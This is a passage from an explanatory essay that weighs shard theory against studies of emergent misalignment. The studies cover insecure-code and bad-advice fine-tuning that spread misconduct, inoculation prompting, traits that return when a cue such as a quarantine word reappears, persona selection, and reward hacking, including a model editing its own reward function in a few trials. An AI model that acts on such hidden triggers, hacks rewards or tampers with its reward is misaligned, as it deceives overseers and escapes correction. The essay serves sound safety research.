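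Jagadeesh and colleagues did not reward a trait in one domain and penalise it in another, so their results can't show whether broad traits survive when reward depends on the domain. To learn more about exceptions, they could add a condition that rewards a model for volunteering warnings in health conversations and penalises it for doing so in legal ones, then test the model on engineering.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice. One had already been through reinforcement learning for good traits, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Both became much worse on a health test, losing 0.31 and 0.35 points. On general questions about alignment, however, the first lost only 0.07 points while the second lost 0.46. The earlier training seems to have kept the effects of the later training closer to medicine, which fits the prediction that order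 matters. But the researchers acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

### The same answers to different requests

In the original study of insecure code, Betley and colleagues included a control that kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the usual tests. So the broad misalignment depended on the context in which the assistant gave the insecure code, and supplying it on request was not deceptive.

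This fits a central idea of shard theory, that training strengthens the computations behind an act and that different computations can produce the same act. But the theory did not predict that a request for teaching material would make such a difference. And because this was supervised fine-tuning, the flawed code the model was trained on did not come from its own computations.

Tan and colleagues turned the control into a technique, *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove it afterwards. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. In another, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil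 assistant. It still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report similar results in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained small models on programs that cheat tests, sentiment ratings with a misleading pattern, flattering answers to mathematics problems and toxic replies from an online forum. In each setting, at least some instructions that asked for the unwanted behaviour reduced it later. The wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

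The policy-gradient formula suggests why this works. In the simple dog network, the size of an update is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the behaviour. If a model would cheat 5% of the time under a neutral prompt, this factor is 0.95. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 90%, the factor falls to 0.1, so an example of cheating changes the model only about a tenth as much. Part of that smaller change then goes to circuits that respond to the instruction. Tan and colleagues similarly explain that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

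This explanation implies that an instruction should inoculate better if it makes the model misbehave before training. Wichers and colleagues found this relationship in four of five cases, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet several worked. An example of cheating in the prompt also worked very well, though it hadn't caused any cheating before training, so the size of the update can't be the whole explanation.

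### What remains of an inoculated trait

If training assigns part of the credit to the instruction, the trait should return when the instruction does. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they repeated the Hitler experiment with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every training example. Without inoculation, the models had claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the unusual format. Most of the inoculated models almost never made this claim without an instruction, but they made it nearly every time when the researchers put the training instruction back.

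Dubiński and colleagues also tried the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning, and the models still claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never made the claim and others made it 90% of the time, although all had been trained in the same way. After training with a different inoculation instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the trait. Shard theory predicted that the trait would survive behind a cue. It did not predict how broad the cue would be, though it can accommodate these differences.

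The educational control showed a similar effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on requests for teaching material gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues presented the test questions as material for a class. The rate was close to zero with the ordinary questions, and also for models trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version in which the training prompts contain an invented word for a quarantined environment. On familiar kinds of test, the models' misalignment score rose from 0.21 without a cue to 0.51 when the prompt said they were in quarantine. On less familiar tests, it rose from 0.17 to 0.37. Prompts that said the models were not in quarantine often raised the score too, by amounts that varied widely between training runs. An assistant with an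 exception for emergencies might similarly apply it when told there is no emergency.

A network may represent an instruction and its opposite in much the same way, even though a person would not regard them as similar. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests this in two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with two behaviours. The best predictor of whether a prompt would bring back an inoculated behaviour was how closely the network's internal state just before it answered resembled its state in training. Similarity of wording or meaning predicted this less well. The third step of the shard-theory argument, in the form that the formula supports, predicts this result. But the evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet changed the internal state alone to see whether the behaviour follows.

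A result from Tan and colleagues fits less well. Putting a meaningless string of characters in front of every example of insecure code did not stop the misalignment from spreading. Only instructions that described the unwanted behaviour did. Saxena's tags and ducks also described nothing harmful, yet they contained the misalignment almost completely. The two studies used different models and different bad examples. Saxena's cues also changed the form of the answer, which may have made the network more likely to use them. Shard theory allows either outcome and does not predict when the behaviour will become tied to a cue.

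### From supervised examples to reinforcement

In Anthropic's reinforcement-learning experiment, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using it to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues asked why it seemed to work better there than in their own experiments. One possible reason is that a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers. To imitate this, they had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction, then trained it on those answers. With the instruction present, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Changed versions of the instruction no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not a third model.

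They also found that including written reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers, with or without the reasoning that had led to them, which typically said that the user wanted an incorrect answer. Misalignment under the original instruction was 3.1% with the reasoning, 6.3% when they removed it, and 18.4% in an earlier version without any. This is some of the better evidence for shard theory's claim that the process behind an answer affects what training teaches, though the reasoning could also help simply by adding harmless text to each example.

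Other evidence from reinforcement learning is unclear. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results outside a company's training system. A prompt that asked the model to hack led to the highest average misalignment of any prompt, the opposite of what Anthropic found. When a reader pointed this out, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions.

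Turner has since worked on a related technique with Ariana Azarbal and others. They collect a model's answers to prompts that discourage misconduct, and train the model as if it had given those answers to prompts that permit misconduct. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt allows misconduct. This uses the shard-theory idea in reverse, since the developers move good behaviour into a context where it would not otherwise have occurred and reward it there.

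### When principles conflict

None of these studies trained a model on a general rule with an exception and then tested it on cases where the two conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such conflicts in finished models. They generated scenarios in which a model must favour one of two legitimate principles because it cannot satisfy both. They gave these to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

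If shard theory is right, we should expect disagreement in these scenarios, because training has strengthened both principles and a small difference in strength could decide the outcome. But almost any other account would also lead us to expect it, since the companies want their models to behave differently and a written specification may leave open which principle should prevail. The companies don't publish their models' reward histories, so nobody can use shard theory to predict which principle will win in which model. The result is therefore only consistent with the theory. A company could test the theory by varying how closely each scenario resembled its training examples for one principle or the other, while keeping the stakes the same.

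### Characters learned from text

Many researchers explain the spread of misconduct differently. In their *persona selection* account, Marks and colleagues (2026) propose that a model learns to imitate many characters while it learns to predict text. Later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, and adjusts its traits. Training a model on examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without warning the user would then move it towards a character who does such things, and that character might also praise Nazis. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, the same answer doesn't suggest such a character.

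This account explains the spread between behaviours, which shard theory leaves open. Researchers have also found some evidence for it inside networks. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found directions in a network's activity that correspond to toxic characters, and pushing the activity along these directions made the model misbehave on many kinds of task. Dupré la Tour, one of Wang's co-authors, also found features corresponding to a helpful assistant that training on bad advice had suppressed. Reactivating them made the model behave well again.

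Tan and colleagues showed that a model's earlier training affects what it learns from later training. They first taught a small model that it speaks German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers that followed "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same German answers made the model speak German as Bob too. A developer who knows only the current rewards therefore cannot predict how widely a model will apply what it learns.

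A single good or bad character explains only part of a model's behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misconduct in eight open models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds of misconduct they showed. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models' scores on many alignment tests and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107. A single underlying factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, which is more than chance would produce.

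The experiments with cues suggest a combination of the two accounts. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas" because their models behaved like entirely different characters depending on small details of the prompt. The characters may come from pretraining, as Marks and colleagues propose, while later training determines which character appears in which situation. An assistant trained on a rule with an exception might then have two characters, one that serves operators and one that protects customers. Each could be consistent and recognisable, but the assistant could still switch between them at the wrong moment.

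### What Turner changed his mind about

In 2022, Turner argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. He no longer accepts this argument. He now says that he was mostly thinking of agents like his diamond robot, and did not fully understand that language models are already literate when reinforcement learning begins. He concedes that a language model may already represent reward at that point, which brings his view closer to the persona account.

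The revision makes shard theory more plausible as an account of language models, but it also makes the theory's predictions less definite. If a model can begin with concepts of villains, grades and danger, reward can strengthen whichever of them are active. Emergent misalignment is then not very surprising, but predicting it would require knowing which concepts were active during the training examples, and this cannot be determined from the rewards alone.

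Turner still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that seeks reward for its own sake. He distinguishes seeking reward in this way from most of what people call reward hacking, such as writing fixed answers into a program to pass its tests. A model that does this has found an unintended way to do what the task rewards, but it has not tried to alter the reward or shown that it would give up the task for reward. He points out that when an earlier Anthropic experiment gave Claude the opportunity to change its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

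He has also described a result that would prove him wrong. After standard training, a model would have to choose higher reward without completing the task over completing the task without higher reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward itself. He thinks the model's written reasoning would not be enough to show this, because a model that writes about getting a high reward may mean doing the task well, may be repeating what it has read about AI systems, or may want the reward for some further purpose.
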